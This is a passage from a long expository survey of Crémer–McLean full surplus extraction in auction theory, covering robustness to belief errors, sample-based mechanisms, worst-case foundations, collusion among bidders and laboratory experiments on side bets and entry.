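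The designer can protect herself by giving a discount, as Chen and Xiong's mechanisms do when the prior changes slightly. The discount must equal the error in the probability times the difference between the payments in two states. That difference is 25 here, so an error of two percentage points requires a discount of .5. In the bet for Myerson's bidders whose values match with probability .51, the difference is about 1,100. A low bidder who thinks the rival is equally likely to be low or high expects to lose 11 on that bet, which is more than the object is worth to them.

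### Sets of beliefs

In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, Lopomo and colleagues give each type t a set of beliefs, Π(t), instead of a single belief. The designer knows the set but not which belief in it the agent holds. In a second interpretation, due to the economist Truman Bewley, the agents themselves are unsure. Each considers several probability distributions and definitely prefers one contract to another only if its expected cost is lower under all of them.

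Lopomo and colleagues define two versions of extraction:

- In *full extraction*, type t's own contract costs it at most v(t) under every belief in Π(t), and exactly v(t) under at least one of them. Every other contract costs it at least v(t) under every belief in Π(t).
- In *weak full extraction*, each set Π(t) needs to contain only one belief under which t's own contract costs exactly v(t) and every other contract costs at least v(t).

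The weak version doesn't help a designer who worries about her own mistakes, because her menu works only if she happens to pick the right belief from each set. It makes more sense for Bewley's agents, because no other contract on the menu is then cheaper than their own under every belief in their set.

The condition for full extraction is convex independence applied to sets, meaning that no belief in Π(t) is a weighted average of beliefs from the other types' sets. For weak full extraction, it is enough that the designer can pick one belief from each set so that the chosen beliefs are convexly independent. The proofs build the same contracts as before, but the bet must now separate whole sets of beliefs.

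Lopomo and colleagues prove that the condition is sufficient for full extraction, but the only necessary condition they show is that no type's set contains all the others. The averaging argument from the original theorem gives the exact condition. If some belief in Π(t) is a weighted average of beliefs from other types' sets, v(t) must again be at least the same average of those types' rents. The designer can therefore extract every profile of rents only if the sets are convexly independent.

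### Contaminated beliefs

In the paper's main example, *contamination*, the designer has a guess π(t) of each type's belief, and the true belief could be any mixture (1 − ε)π(t) + επ′, where π′ is arbitrary. Lopomo and colleagues show that if the guesses are convexly independent, full extraction is still possible when ε is small enough and fails when ε is large enough.

In the three-type example, type A gives the first state a probability of at least .6(1 − ε), and types B and C give it at most .2 + .8ε. These ranges do not overlap as long as ε is below 2/7, or about .29. At ε = .1, for example, A's probability is at least .54 and C's is at most .28. The designer has to make A's contract acceptable to an A who gives the first state probability .54 and deter a C who gives it .28. A contract that pays out 17.7 in the first state and charges 20.8 in the others does both.

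The table shows how A's contract changes with ε. The last two columns assume that the designer's guesses are correct, and the last one includes a contract for B built the same way and a flat 10 for C.

| ε | A pays in the first state | A pays in the other states | A's expected payment | Designer's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| .05 | −13.0 | 17.3 | −.9 | 3.45 |
| .1 | −17.7 | 20.8 | −2.3 | 2.62 |
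| .2 | −43.3 | 40 | −10 | −2 |
| .25 | −110 | 90 | −30 | −14 |
| 2/7 or more | no contract works | | | |

"Full extraction" is weaker here than the name suggests. It requires A to pay its whole rent only under the least favorable belief, and under any other belief the designer pays A to take part. No other bets that meet the definition cost her less when her guesses are correct. A flat charge of 10, which only C accepts, earns 3.33 whatever the types believe. Once ε passes about .06, the flat charge does better than the full-extraction menu. Lopomo and colleagues chose the looser definition because a stricter one would leave only flat charges when the sets of beliefs are rich.

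The menu can work under more contamination when the types' beliefs are farther apart. Myerson's bidders think the rival is low with probability 2/3 or 1/3, so the contamination ε must be below 1/4. If the probabilities were .51 and .49, ε would have to be below 2%.

### When one contract is all that is left

When ε is above 2/7, the belief sets of any two of the three types overlap. At ε = .3, for example, both A and B might hold the belief (.43, .43, .14). Suppose the designer wants each type's own contract to have the lowest expected cost under every belief that type might hold. Then under any belief that both A and B might hold, A's contract must cost no more than B's and B's no more than A's, so the two have the same expected cost. If these shared beliefs fill out a region of full dimension, the two contracts must charge the same amount in every state, which makes them identical.

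When this is true of every pair of types, the designer can offer only one contract. Lopomo and colleagues then ask which contract is best. The participating type with the lowest rent, t₁, must expect to pay at most v(t₁) under every belief it might hold. If the designer's own belief about the state is one of these, she also expects to collect at most v(t₁) per participant. A flat charge of v(t₁), an ordinary posted price, collects exactly that much, so it is the best she can do without losing t₁. In the example, she earns most by giving up A and B and charging C a flat 10.

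When each type has a set of beliefs, the dispute between Heifetz and Neeman and their critics has a clear answer. Full extraction is neither generically possible nor generically impossible, in the topological sense or in the sense based on shyness. If every set is a small region around one of several convexly independent beliefs, full extraction remains possible after any slight change to the sets. If one type's set contains all the others with some margin, full extraction remains impossible after any slight change. Each outcome therefore holds throughout an open region of cases, so neither is negligible.

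Agents' doubts can also help a seller. Lopomo and colleagues cite a result by Subir Bose and Arup Daripa about bidders who hold contaminated beliefs and judge every option by its worst case. The seller can take almost all of these bidders' surplus with a modified Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, even though their values are independent.

### Putting data into the bet

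A seller with records of earlier auctions could try to learn the distribution of bidders' values. Fu and colleagues suppose that the true distribution is one of m candidates, each with full rank, and that the seller can draw samples from it. Each sample lists every bidder's value and is drawn independently of the current auction.

A seller who uses samples to guess the right candidate, then runs the auction designed for it, will sometimes guess wrong. Suppose Myerson's two bidders have the same value with probability q, and q is either .6 or .4. One sample points to the wrong candidate 40% of the time. Using the same fees for both candidates doesn't work either. Let L and H be the fees a bidder pays when the rival is low and high. A low bidder accepts in both cases only if .6L + .4H and .4L + .6H are both at most zero. A high bidder's expected fees in the two cases are the same two expressions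 in reverse order, so the seller can't use the fees to take any of the high bidder's surplus in either case.

Fu and colleagues prove a much starker version. Their two candidate distributions differ only in a slight tilt ε toward one bidder or the other having the higher value, and telling them apart takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². Without samples, no dominant-strategy auction that bidders accept under both candidates earns more than a fixed amount, while the surplus can be arbitrarily large.

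Their solution leaves the question of the true distribution unanswered and makes the fee depend on the sample. In the example, one sampled pair of values is enough:

| | Sampled values match | Sampled values differ |
|---|---|---|
| Rival bids 10 | Bidder receives 540 | Bidder pays 630 |
| Rival bids 100 | Bidder pays 540 | Bidder receives 540 |

A low bidder breaks even on average whether q is .6 or .4. A high bidder's rent from the second-price auction is 36 if q = .6 and 54 if q = .4, and the bidder expects to pay that amount in each case. The seller takes the whole surplus either way, 73 or 82, without learning which distribution is the true one. According to the abstract of the published version, *Full surplus extraction from samples* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2021), the samples go into the payments and are "not for statistical inference".

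In general, m − d + 1 samples are enough, where m is the number of candidate distributions and d is the dimension of the linear space they span. Two different distributions are always linearly independent, so a pair needs one sample. Suppose instead that the probability q of a match is .3, .4 or .6. All three distributions are mixtures of "always match" and "never match", so d is 2 and the seller needs two samples. With one sample, the three distributions lie on a line and are linearly dependent. With two samples, the probabilities also depend on q², so the distributions lie on a curve and are linearly independent. The second reviewer had the same effect in the example of the shop with a continuum of buyers. The bound is tight, since for any m and any smaller d some families of candidates need that many samples.

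A seller who knows the joint distribution except for which of the n bidders is which may face as many as n! candidate distributions.

Fu and colleagues would direct the criticism of full extraction at the bidders' precise knowledge and at interim participation, and they conclude that the seller's precise knowledge may not be what makes it so implausible. The example supports them, because the bidders still have to know the true q and accept the fee before they see the sample. It also shows that a seller who doesn't know q needs large stakes, here 540 or more for a rent of at most 54. If q were .51 or .49, the same construction would need stakes of more than 56,000. The theorem can get full extraction from one nearly uninformative observation because it puts no limit on the bets.

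### Estimating the whole distribution

Few sellers could write down a short list of distributions that is sure to include the true one. Albert and colleagues study a seller who estimates the distribution from samples and builds a confidence set around the estimate that contains the true distribution with high probability. They look for the best mechanism in which the buyer is willing to take part and reports truthfully under every distribution in the set. If the set contains only the estimate, this is the usual Bayesian mechanism. If it contains every possible distribution, the mechanism must satisfy ex post participation, and truthful reporting must be best for the buyer after every signal.

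In one example, a buyer values an object at 1 with probability 2/3 and at 3 with probability 1/3. The seller later sees a signal that is high with probability .25 if the value is 1 and .75 if it is 3. If she charges 4 after a high signal and nothing after a low one, the two types pay 1 and 3 on average, and she earns the full surplus of 5/3. If she knows each probability only to within .1, she has to lower both charges by .4 so that a buyer with value 1 who thinks a high signal has probability .35 will still accept. Her revenue falls to 19/15, or about 1.27.

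Albert and colleagues give this as the robust seller's revenue, but it is the highest only among rules that always sell. If she instead waits for the signal, then asks for 3 if it is high and 1 if it is low, she earns 4/3 whatever the buyer believes. With ten percentage points of uncertainty, the simple bet already does worse than this signal-based price.

The number of samples she needs depends on how far each belief lies from the convex hull of the others. Call the smallest such distance γ. Albert and colleagues prove that she comes within k of the full surplus if the number of samples is at least

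(200S³T/p) × ln²(18(T + 1)v/(kγ)) × (72v/(kγ))²,

where S is the number of states, T the number of types, p the probability of the rarest type and v the highest value. Apart from the logarithm, halving γ multiplies the requirement by four. For the two types and two signals above and a loss of at most .1, the formula gives more than two trillion samples. Albert and colleagues call it a very loose upper bound, and in their simulations far fewer were enough.

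In the simulations, the values run from 1 to 10, the signal has ten levels, and the correlation is .5. A seller who treats her estimate as exact loses money on average with few samples, and even with 10,000 she does no better than a seller who uses no bets. The robust mechanism earns about the same as the one without bets until roughly 10,000 samples and clearly more after that. With few samples, the seller does better if she merges the ten signal levels into two or five, because she has fewer probabilities to estimate. She could collect 10,000 samples from online advertising auctions but not from sales of oil fields.

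More data does not always solve the problem. Suppose the possible distributions include a sequence that approaches a distribution without convex independence. Albert and colleagues prove, under a technical condition on the sequence, that no procedure with a finite number of samples can guarantee any fixed share of the best revenue. Bets that the buyer would accept under all of these distributions must be limited in size, so revenue near the limit cannot stay high if revenue at the limit is very low. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a finite list of candidate distributions, which cannot come arbitrarily close to a distribution outside the list.

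An earlier paper, Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo (2015), *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design*, models imprecision differently. Several values share each belief, and the distinct beliefs are linearly independent. The seller can then learn the buyer's belief at no cost, using a scoring rule that breaks even, but she can do no better than post the best price for that belief. As more values share each belief, her revenue quickly falls to what an ordinary reserve price earns. In their 2016 paper, Albert and colleagues cite this as proof that even slight uncertainty about beliefs can remove the advantage of bets. The result is closer to Neeman's point, since the seller in the model knows every possible belief exactly and her revenue falls because beliefs reveal less and less about values.

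### Using what the buyer knows

In Tang and colleagues' model, the seller has a secret signal that is either exact or random. Fu and colleagues' method does not apply to this seller, because all types share the same belief when the signal is random. She relies instead on the buyer, who knows whether the signal is exact or random.

Suppose she wants at least a share C of the buyer's value when the signal is accurate. Tang and colleagues show that the largest share R of the best ordinary revenue that she can guarantee when it is not is the lowest value, over all positive β, of

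(1 + β) − C(β + β²) ln(1 + 1/β).

The two guarantees described earlier are the points on this curve where C = 1 and where C = R. If she reveals the signal by sometimes using it as a price, C and R add up to at most 1. She can get both in full if the average value is no higher than the best ordinary price, as with exponential values. To do so, she ties the price to the signal and has the buyer accept the price without seeing it.

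### The best worst case

A seller who doesn't trust any of her estimates of beliefs can compare mechanisms by the lowest revenue each might earn. Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, use this standard to examine a common response to Wilson, which was to turn to simple dominant-strategy mechanisms. Nobody had shown that such a seller would choose a simple mechanism, and she might do better with a more complicated one.

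A dominant-strategy mechanism earns the same expected revenue whatever bidders believe about each other, because their beliefs do not affect what they do. The working paper *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* looks for a *maxmin foundation*, a proof that no other mechanism has a higher worst-case expected revenue.

Myerson's example with correlated bidders shows how this can happen. With a reserve price of 100, the seller earns 66 2/3 whatever the bidders believe. Suppose she knows how often each pair of values occurs, and high bidders correctly think the rival is low with probability 1/3. But low bidders think the rival is equally likely to be low or high, when the true probability of low is 2/3. The seller can offer low bidders a bet they consider fair, which pays them x if the rival is low and charges them x if the rival is high. A high bidder who pretends to be low expects to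 lose x/3 on the bet, so the seller can charge honest high bidders at most x/3 more. But low bidders face a low rival two times in three, so she pays each of them x/3 on average. Since low and high bidders are equally common, the bet earns her nothing.

No other mechanism does better against these beliefs, so 66 2/3 is the best guarantee. Low bidders' beliefs are exactly the average of the true probabilities for low and high bidders, which makes any bet's gains and losses cancel. A similar construction works with more than two values if the only lies that matter to the seller are slight understatements, but it does not work in every case.

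Because such beliefs do not come from a common prior, bidders may be willing to bet against each other. *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, a comment on Chung and Ely, bases an objection on these side bets. Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction for three bidders and, for a small commission, lets the first two bet with each other on the third one's bid. The third bidder gains nothing from the bet and the first two cannot affect its outcome, so honest bidding is still dominant for everyone. The seller never earns less than she would without the betting, and she earns more whenever the first two disagree enough to bet. The dominant-strategy mechanism therefore has the best worst-case revenue, but another mechanism has the same worst case and sometimes earns more.

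Zhou (2025) studies the question more generally, for a designer who has a belief about only part of what the agent knows, such as how much of a resource the agent needs. For the rest, such as how the agent would trade one resource for another, she knows only what is possible. Zhou looks for the conditions under which a mechanism that relies only on the part she has a belief about gives her the best worst-case outcome.

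### Common values without known signals

Side bets are especially tempting in common-value auctions, where the bidders' signals are naturally correlated. In the earlier example of an asset worth 0 or 90, the seller chose prices of 180 and −90 on the assumption that signals are correct with probability 2/3. If they are actually correct 60% of the time, a buyer with a bad signal expects to pay 39.6 for something worth 36 and refuses. The seller then earns 25.2 on average, while a fixed price of 30 would earn her 30. If the signals are correct 70% of the time, a buyer with a good signal refuses instead, and the seller earns 11.7 on average, while the same fixed price would earn her 15.

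Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, study a seller who knows the distribution of the asset's value but nothing about the bidders' information. They find that a *proportional auction* maximizes her worst-case profit across all the information the bidders might have. Each bidder submits a number that works like a demand for part of the asset. In the standard cases, the seller fills all demands if they total less than the supply, and otherwise rations the asset in proportion to them. Every bidder pays the same price per unit, which depends only on the total demand. The closest real example that Brooks and Du could find is the voucher auctions that privatized Soviet state assets in the 1990s.

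With two bidders, a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and no production cost, this auction earns at least 56% of the asset's expected value, whatever the bidders know and whichever equilibrium they play. As the number of bidders grows, the guarantee approaches the entire expected gain from trade, even if the seller is somewhat wrong about the distribution of the value.

The worst information for the seller consists of independent signals, with an expected value that depends on their sum. Side bets would earn her nothing in this case, because a bidder's own signal does not change his belief about the others' signals. In the proportional auction, a bidder can always avoid losing money by submitting zero, whatever the others do, while a side bet is worth accepting only if he trusts the probabilities behind it. However, the seller gives up a large part of the surplus when there are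 few bidders. She could take nearly all of it with side bets if she knew how the signals were correlated.

Brooks and Du raise the objection that the bidders in their model know how everyone's information is generated, so the seller could simply ask them. They answer that this shared knowledge is only a convenient description of how people behave, and that real bidders could not put it into words. They also concede that assuming the seller knows nothing about the bidders' information is as extreme as assuming the seller knows it exactly.

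## Collusion, rival equilibria and laboratory tests

Even a seller who knows every bidder's beliefs exactly may fail to collect the whole surplus, because the theorem guarantees only that honest reporting is an equilibrium. Bidders may play a different equilibrium or agree on their reports in advance. In laboratory experiments, many people don't bid as the theory predicts.

### When everyone claims to be low

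Suppose both of Myerson's bidders always report 10. The seller tosses a coin, sells the object to one of them for 10, and pays each of them 15 on the side bets. A low bidder gains 15. A high bidder gains 60 on average, because they also have an even chance of buying something worth 100 for 10. A bidder who reported 100 instead would win and pay 100, so a high bidder would gain nothing and a low bidder would lose 90. Neither type gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium too. The seller pays out 20 every time instead of earning 70 on average, and the bidders do much better than in the honest equilibrium.

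Myerson removes this equilibrium by changing the payments while keeping the same rule for who wins:

| Reports | Who gets the object | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | Either, by coin toss | Each bidder pays 100 |
| One 100, one 10 | The bidder who reports 100 | The winner pays nothing, the low bidder pays 40 |
| Both 10 | Either, by coin toss | Each bidder receives 15 |

Honest bidders still break even. A low bidder expects 2/3 × (15 + 5) − 1/3 × 40 = 0, and a high bidder expects 1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × (50 − 100) = 0. But a low bidder now does better by reporting 10 than by reporting 100, whatever the rival reports. If the rival reports 10, the low bidder gains 20 instead of 10. If the rival reports 100, the low bidder loses 40 instead of 95.

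A high bidder can work this out, and so expects the rival to report 10 at least a third of the time. Reporting 100 instead of 10 earns the high bidder 35 more if the rival reports 10 and 10 less if the rival reports 100, so it raises expected profit whenever the chance of a low report is above 2/9. Honest reporting is therefore the only equilibrium once both bidders take part. But the repair makes the auction riskier, because a high bidder may now pay 100 and get nothing, whereas nobody could lose more than 30 under the original payments.

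Rival equilibria exist even when honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Nishimura notes that in the five-value second-price auction with fees, one bidder could always bid 40 and the other always 0. The bidder who bids 40 gets the object for nothing and collects 18, while the other pays a fee of 42 whatever they bid. This works only if the second bidder has to take part, since otherwise they would stay out.

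When all bidders report at the same time, rival equilibria cannot always be eliminated. *Unique Implementation of the Full Surplus Extraction Outcome in Auctions* (Brusco 1998) gives an example in which no mechanism makes full extraction the only Bayesian equilibrium outcome. In the standard auction model, however, a mechanism with several stages can make it the only *perfect* Bayesian equilibrium outcome. This stricter concept requires each bidder's choice to be best at every stage, given what the bidder has seen so far, which rules out equilibria that rely on plans nobody would carry out.

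Having Myerson's bidders report in turn would not be enough, because the last bidder would already know how the side bet would turn out and would take it only if they would win. Hitoshi Matsushima, and later Chen and Xiong, also studied how to make full extraction the only outcome, but Nishimura judged the mechanisms in this literature either more complicated than Crémer and McLean's auctions or impossible to run in a laboratory.

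### Bidders who agree on their reports

A unique equilibrium does not protect the seller from bidders who collude. Under Myerson's repaired payments, two honest high bidders together pay 200 for an object worth 100. If they both report 10, they get the object and 30 in cash. Each would be tempted to break the deal by reporting 100, so they need a way to enforce it, such as a payment between them.

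Bidders gain more from agreeing to report low values when the correlation is weaker, because the bets are larger. When their values match with probability .51, each bidder receives 540 if both report low, so together they can collect more than 1,000 from the seller for an object worth at most 100.

Suppose that the bidders know each other's values and can pass the object and money between them afterwards. The object then ends up with whoever values it more, whatever they report, so they choose the pair of reports with the lowest total payment. A seller who always sells can prevent this only by making the total the same for every pair of reports. Call this total T, and let b be what a bidder who reports 10 pays when the other reports 100. A high bidder compares honesty with a report of 10:

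- If the rival reports 10, honesty brings 100 − (T − b) and the lie brings 50 − T/2.
- If the rival reports 100, honesty brings 50 − T/2 and the lie brings −b.

The difference is 50 − T/2 + b in both cases, so the high bidder's beliefs about the rival no longer matter and the seller cannot use them. The high bidder is honest only if b is at least T/2 − 50. A low bidder takes part only if q(5 − T/2) is at least (1 − q)b, where q is the probability that the two values match. Together, these conditions limit T to at most 100 − 90q.

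At q = .51, the seller can collect at most 54.1 this way, compared with 77.05 when bidders don't collude. She does better by setting a fixed price of 100, which earns 100 − 50q, or 74.5. Colluding bidders can't lower that price, and selling to low pairs some of the time would only reduce her revenue. As q approaches 1/2, her revenue approaches 75, the most she could earn from independent bidders, so collusion removes the jump at independence.

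Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, prove a result of this kind for public goods, with colluders who don't know each other's types. A government decides how much of the good to produce for two people, each of whom has a high or low value for it, and how much to tax each. It cares about their welfare, but any cost they don't cover must be paid from taxes that distort the rest of the economy. Without collusion, even a slight correlation between their valuations would let the government produce the efficient amount and leave them no rent.

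In Laffont and Martimort's model, an outsider proposes a deal after the two agents have accepted the government's rules. Each would tell the outsider their type, and the outsider would tell them what to report and what to pay each other. If either refuses, they play separately under the government's rules. Collusion is harder because the outsider doesn't know their types and so has the same difficulty as the government in getting honest answers. But the model also assumes that the agents keep whatever deal they make, which gives collusion its best chance.

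Laffont and Martimort first show that the government loses nothing by considering only rules under which the outsider can do no better than propose no deal at all. This plays the same part for groups as the revelation principle does for individuals. Under the best such rules, the government again has to choose between efficiency and rent, and it produces inefficient amounts to make collusion less attractive. What happens depends on the strength of the correlation:

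- With weak positive correlation, the government faces much the same limits as if the two people knew each other's types. These limits loosen as the correlation fades, and with independent types collusion costs the government nothing.
- With almost perfect correlation, the two people rarely have different types. The government can produce nothing when their reports differ, which breaks up the deal at almost no cost, and it comes close to the efficient outcome.

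Unlike Robert's result on continuity, this one does not assume risk aversion or limited losses, so it also covers rich, risk-neutral bidders.

### Selling the whole business to the bidders

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, argue that collusion is usually much less harmful. Their example is a buyer who needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two costs are independent. In a second-price auction, the supplier with the lower bid does the job and receives the higher bid, which is 2/3 on average. But the suppliers can hold their own auction beforehand, in which the winner pays the loser to bid 1, so that the buyer always pays 1.

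Che and Kim change only the payments. The buyer pays 2/3 to the losing supplier, who pays the winner the amount the winner bid. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3. If the costs are .2 and .8, the bids are .57 and .77. The lower-cost supplier does the job for .57 and makes .37, while the other receives .67, pays out .57 and keeps .10. The suppliers cannot raise their joint profit by colluding, because the buyer pays 2/3 whatever they bid and the lower-cost supplier already does the job.

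In the mechanism Che and Kim call "selling the firm" to the coalition, the principal takes a fixed amount equal to what she would have earned on average without collusion, and the agents share whatever is left. Sometimes the best mechanism without collusion is deliberately inefficient, and the agents would like to switch to an efficient outcome. They can't, because they don't know each other's types, and the rents they would have to pay each other for honesty would exceed what they have to share.

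The method fails with two agents whose types are correlated, as Laffont and Martimort's result suggests, because a fixed total means the agents can bet only against each other, and no such bet can punish a lie. Che and Kim find that it works quite generally with three or more agents, so a principal can typically still extract the full surplus.

Kosenok and Severinov's balanced bets protect the seller's revenue from collusion. Take the earlier example in which agents 1 and 2 have independent types and agent 3's type depends on both, and let a low type value an object at 10 and a high type at 100. All three are low with probability 1/8, so the highest value averages 88.75. The seller always charges the group 88.75 in total and gives the object to whoever reports the highest value. Payments within the group let every type break even, and large enough bets among the three punish anyone who lies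 alone. If all three lie together, the seller still receives 88.75.

This solution has two limitations. When all three bidders are low, the group pays 88.75 for an object worth 10. In the models of Che and Kim and of Laffont and Martimort, agents decide whether to take part before they can collude, so they cannot agree to stay away when they learn that they are all low.

Two of the three could also collude against the third. In the same example, suppose agents 1 and 2 always report low while agent 3 stays honest. Agent 3 then pays 60 when low and receives 20 when high. This average loss of 20 goes to agent 1. Che and Kim show that a designer who knows at least two of the colluders can prevent collusion by part of the group, but only for outcomes that would never leave an honest agent with a loss. That condition rules out nearly every mechanism that extracts the full surplus.

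### Bidders with other sellers, and bidders who investigate

Under the theorem, the seller can hold every bidder to the payoff they would get by refusing, which the examples so far have set at zero. Refusing is worth more when the bidder can buy from a competing seller. Suppose two sellers each have an identical object, and one buyer values it at 10 or 100. Each seller can use bets on a public signal to charge each type any average price she likes. If one charges the two types 10 and 100, the other can charge 9 and 99 and win the buyer. They keep undercutting each other until both types pay nothing, as they would with ordinary prices.

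Bidders also have reason to investigate each other, one of the hidden actions Obara studied. Even an imperfect tip can help. Suppose a low bidder can get a tip about the rival's value that is right 60% of the time, and enters only if the tip is that the rival is low. In Myerson's example, where the values match with probability 2/3, the tip is worth 2 on average. If the values match with probability 0.51, it is worth 55.

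These gains come at the seller's expense. Among the explanations Nishimura lists for why nobody sees full-extraction auctions in practice is Sushil Bikhchandani's 2010 work on bidders who acquire information about each other's types. Bidders gain more from learning even a little about a rival when types are less correlated.

### Side bets in the laboratory

An experimenter can remove many of these obstacles by choosing the distribution of values, telling bidders what it is and preventing them from communicating. Nishimura did this for the five-value auctions described earlier, in an online experiment in May 2021 with 150 students at Kansai University in Japan. Eighty students bid in first-price auctions with side bets and 70 in second-price auctions with fees. Each student played 40 rounds against the same anonymous opponent. A table on the bidding page showed how the opponent's bid would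 affect the side payment. Students could not decline to take part, so the experiment tested only how they bid.

The experiment paid students by lottery so that risk-averse students would act as if they were risk neutral. A computer picked one round at random and then a random whole number between −100 and 100. A student received 4,000 yen if their points in that round exceeded the number and 2,000 yen otherwise. Each extra point therefore raised the chance of the larger payment by the same amount.

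| | First-price with side bets | Second-price with fees |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's average revenue | 31.95 | 46.21 |
| Revenue if everyone had bid their value | 25.73 | 25.15 |
| Average result per bidder | −4.36 | −11.69 |
| Average bid minus value | 1.83 | 4.86 |
| Average distance between bid and value | 9.85 | 11.10 |

The seller earned 24% more than predicted in the first-price auctions and 83% more in the second-price ones, but only because the bidders lost money. Nishimura concludes that they would at least sometimes have stayed out if they could. On average, bids were about one grid step away from the true value. Across all second-price rounds, 46% of bids were above value, 19% below and 35% equal to it, although bidding one's value was a dominant strategy.

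The two auctions together created about 23 points of surplus per round, which Nishimura puts at around 90% of the maximum of 26. But giving the object to a bidder chosen at random would create 20, so the auctions achieved only about half of the possible improvement over random allocation.

In the first-price auctions, people overbid less as the rounds went on, and in the last ten rounds revenue did not differ significantly from the prediction. Nishimura suggests that some pairs slowly learned to bid truthfully, since repeatedly ruling out bad strategies leads to truthful bidding in this auction. The full reasoning takes eight steps, however, and even in the last round only about 40% of bidders bid their value. In the second-price auctions, overbidding did not decline significantly, and revenue stayed well above the prediction.

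Students responded to the side bets. They bid more than their value on average, whereas people in ordinary first-price experiments usually bid less.

### Why people overbid

Nishimura mainly suggests spite as the explanation for overbidding in the second-price auctions. Each bidder's fee depends on the other's bid, so a bidder can make the opponent pay more by bidding higher. Suppose a bidder with value 0 bids 10 against an honest opponent. This costs the bidder .75 on average, because the two sometimes tie at 10 and the bidder may have to buy an object that is worthless to them. It costs the opponent 12 on average, 6 through the fee and 6 through a higher price for the object. Even a weak desire to hurt the opponent could therefore make overbidding attractive.

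Small mistakes also cost the students almost nothing. Each round had a one in 40 chance of counting, and each point raised the chance of earning the extra 2,000 yen by one in 201, so a point in one round was worth about a quarter of a yen on average. In the first-price auction, the mildest untruthful bid loses .25 points, or about a sixteenth of a yen. The money therefore gave students little reason to work out the best bid, although they may also have cared about the points themselves.

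Keeping the same pairs throughout also made retaliation and cooperation possible. When one member of a pair overbid, the other tended to as well, and overbidding varied more between pairs than within them. Members of some pairs seem to have retaliated against each other. In the second-price auctions, both members of one pair instead bid 0 in every round from the 18th to the 40th. Each collected 18 points a round plus an even chance of a free object, for a total of about 28 points a round, compared with zero from honest bidding. One of them wrote afterwards that the first zero bid was an attempt to establish cooperation, and the other reported trying to go along with it. They could not talk to each other, and their cooperation depended on playing repeatedly.

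The experiment had no ordinary second-price auction for comparison, so it could not show how much of the overbidding came from the fees. People also overbid in ordinary second-price auctions. In the earlier experiments that Nishimura collects, about 15% to 67% of bids were above value, so the 46% in this experiment is not unusual.

### When bidders can stay out

Nishimura and Hanaki (2024), in *On the Performance of the Crémer–McLean Auction*, added the missing comparison with an ordinary second-price auction and let people choose whether to enter. In the ordinary auction, most participants learned to bid their value. In the auction with fees, entrants overbid by more as the rounds went on, fewer people entered, and the seller did not extract the full surplus. Since most participants learned to bid their value in the ordinary auction, general confusion about second-price auctions cannot explain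 the difference, and the fees must have contributed to it.

Their explanation does not require spite. With risk-neutral bidders, the auction with fees has exactly two symmetric equilibria. Everyone who enters bids their value in both, but everyone enters in one and only some do in the other. Nishimura and Hanaki find that only the equilibrium with partial entry is stable, meaning that play returns to it after a small disturbance. They also find that *replicator dynamics*, a model in which strategies that earn more become more common, explains well how bidding changed over time.

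Myerson's two bidders show why full entry can unravel. In the second-price version, each pays 60 if the rival bids 100 and receives 30 if the rival bids 10. Suppose that a bidder who enters alone gets the object for nothing, with no fee. If everyone enters, both types break even, so they have no strict reason to come. Now let some low bidders stay home while all high bidders still enter:

| Share of low bidders who enter | Low bidder's average result from entering | High bidder's average result from entering |
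|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −1.3 | −.7 |
| 50% | −6.7 | −3.3 |
| None | −13.3 | −6.7 |

Entrants collect money only when they meet a low rival, so each low bidder who leaves makes entering worse for the others. More of them leave, and the losses grow. High bidders then begin to stay out too, and they break even again when no low bidders enter and each high bidder enters with probability 15/16. A low bidder who entered again would lose 11.9 on average, so small disturbances don't bring the low bidders back.

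The seller then earns 64.5 on average, which is less than the 70 she would earn under full extraction and less than the 66 2/3 she would get by asking 100. In this example, full extraction fails even though no bidder makes a mistake. Overbidding makes matters worse, because an entrant who meets a low rival bidding 100 pays 60 instead of receiving 30.

The same fragility applies to any auction that extracts exactly the full surplus, since an honest bidder is always indifferent between entering and staying home. The seller could give every entrant a small payment, but if the payment is 1, a low bidder will still want to leave once more than 7.5% of the other low bidders have left. Nishimura suggests measuring how large a premium would get everyone to take part. Nishimura also quotes the economist Paul Milgrom's warning that real bidders often refuse to take part in an auction that "seems strange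 or unfair", in which case a premium that only covers the risk may be too small.

### Bets on an outside signal

Side bets have done much better in experiments where they did not depend on another participant. Nishimura describes two studies by Krajbich and colleagues, from 2009 and 2017, in which people had to pay for a public good and were tempted to understate how much they valued it. Each person's tax depended on a noisy signal of their own value, which came from a brain scan in the 2009 study and was simulated by a computer in the 2017 study. The taxes were designed to make honesty a dominant strategy and to let everyone at least break even on average. According to Nishimura, these mechanisms performed surprisingly well.

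If a scan reads a person's value correctly two times in three, the odds are the same as in Myerson's auction, and someone who claims a low value can take exactly Myerson's side bet, with the scan in place of the rival's report. But nobody can hurt another participant by changing the scan, two participants cannot agree on what it will show, and the odds do not change if other people stay away.

These experiments concerned public goods instead of auctions and used different rules and participants, so the comparison is not a clean test. Nishimura nevertheless thinks that the added interaction between bidders, combined with their limited reasoning and motives such as spite, might explain the untruthful bids. Nishimura and Hanaki's finding is consistent with this, because in their account entry unravels when each bidder's choice affects the others' bets.
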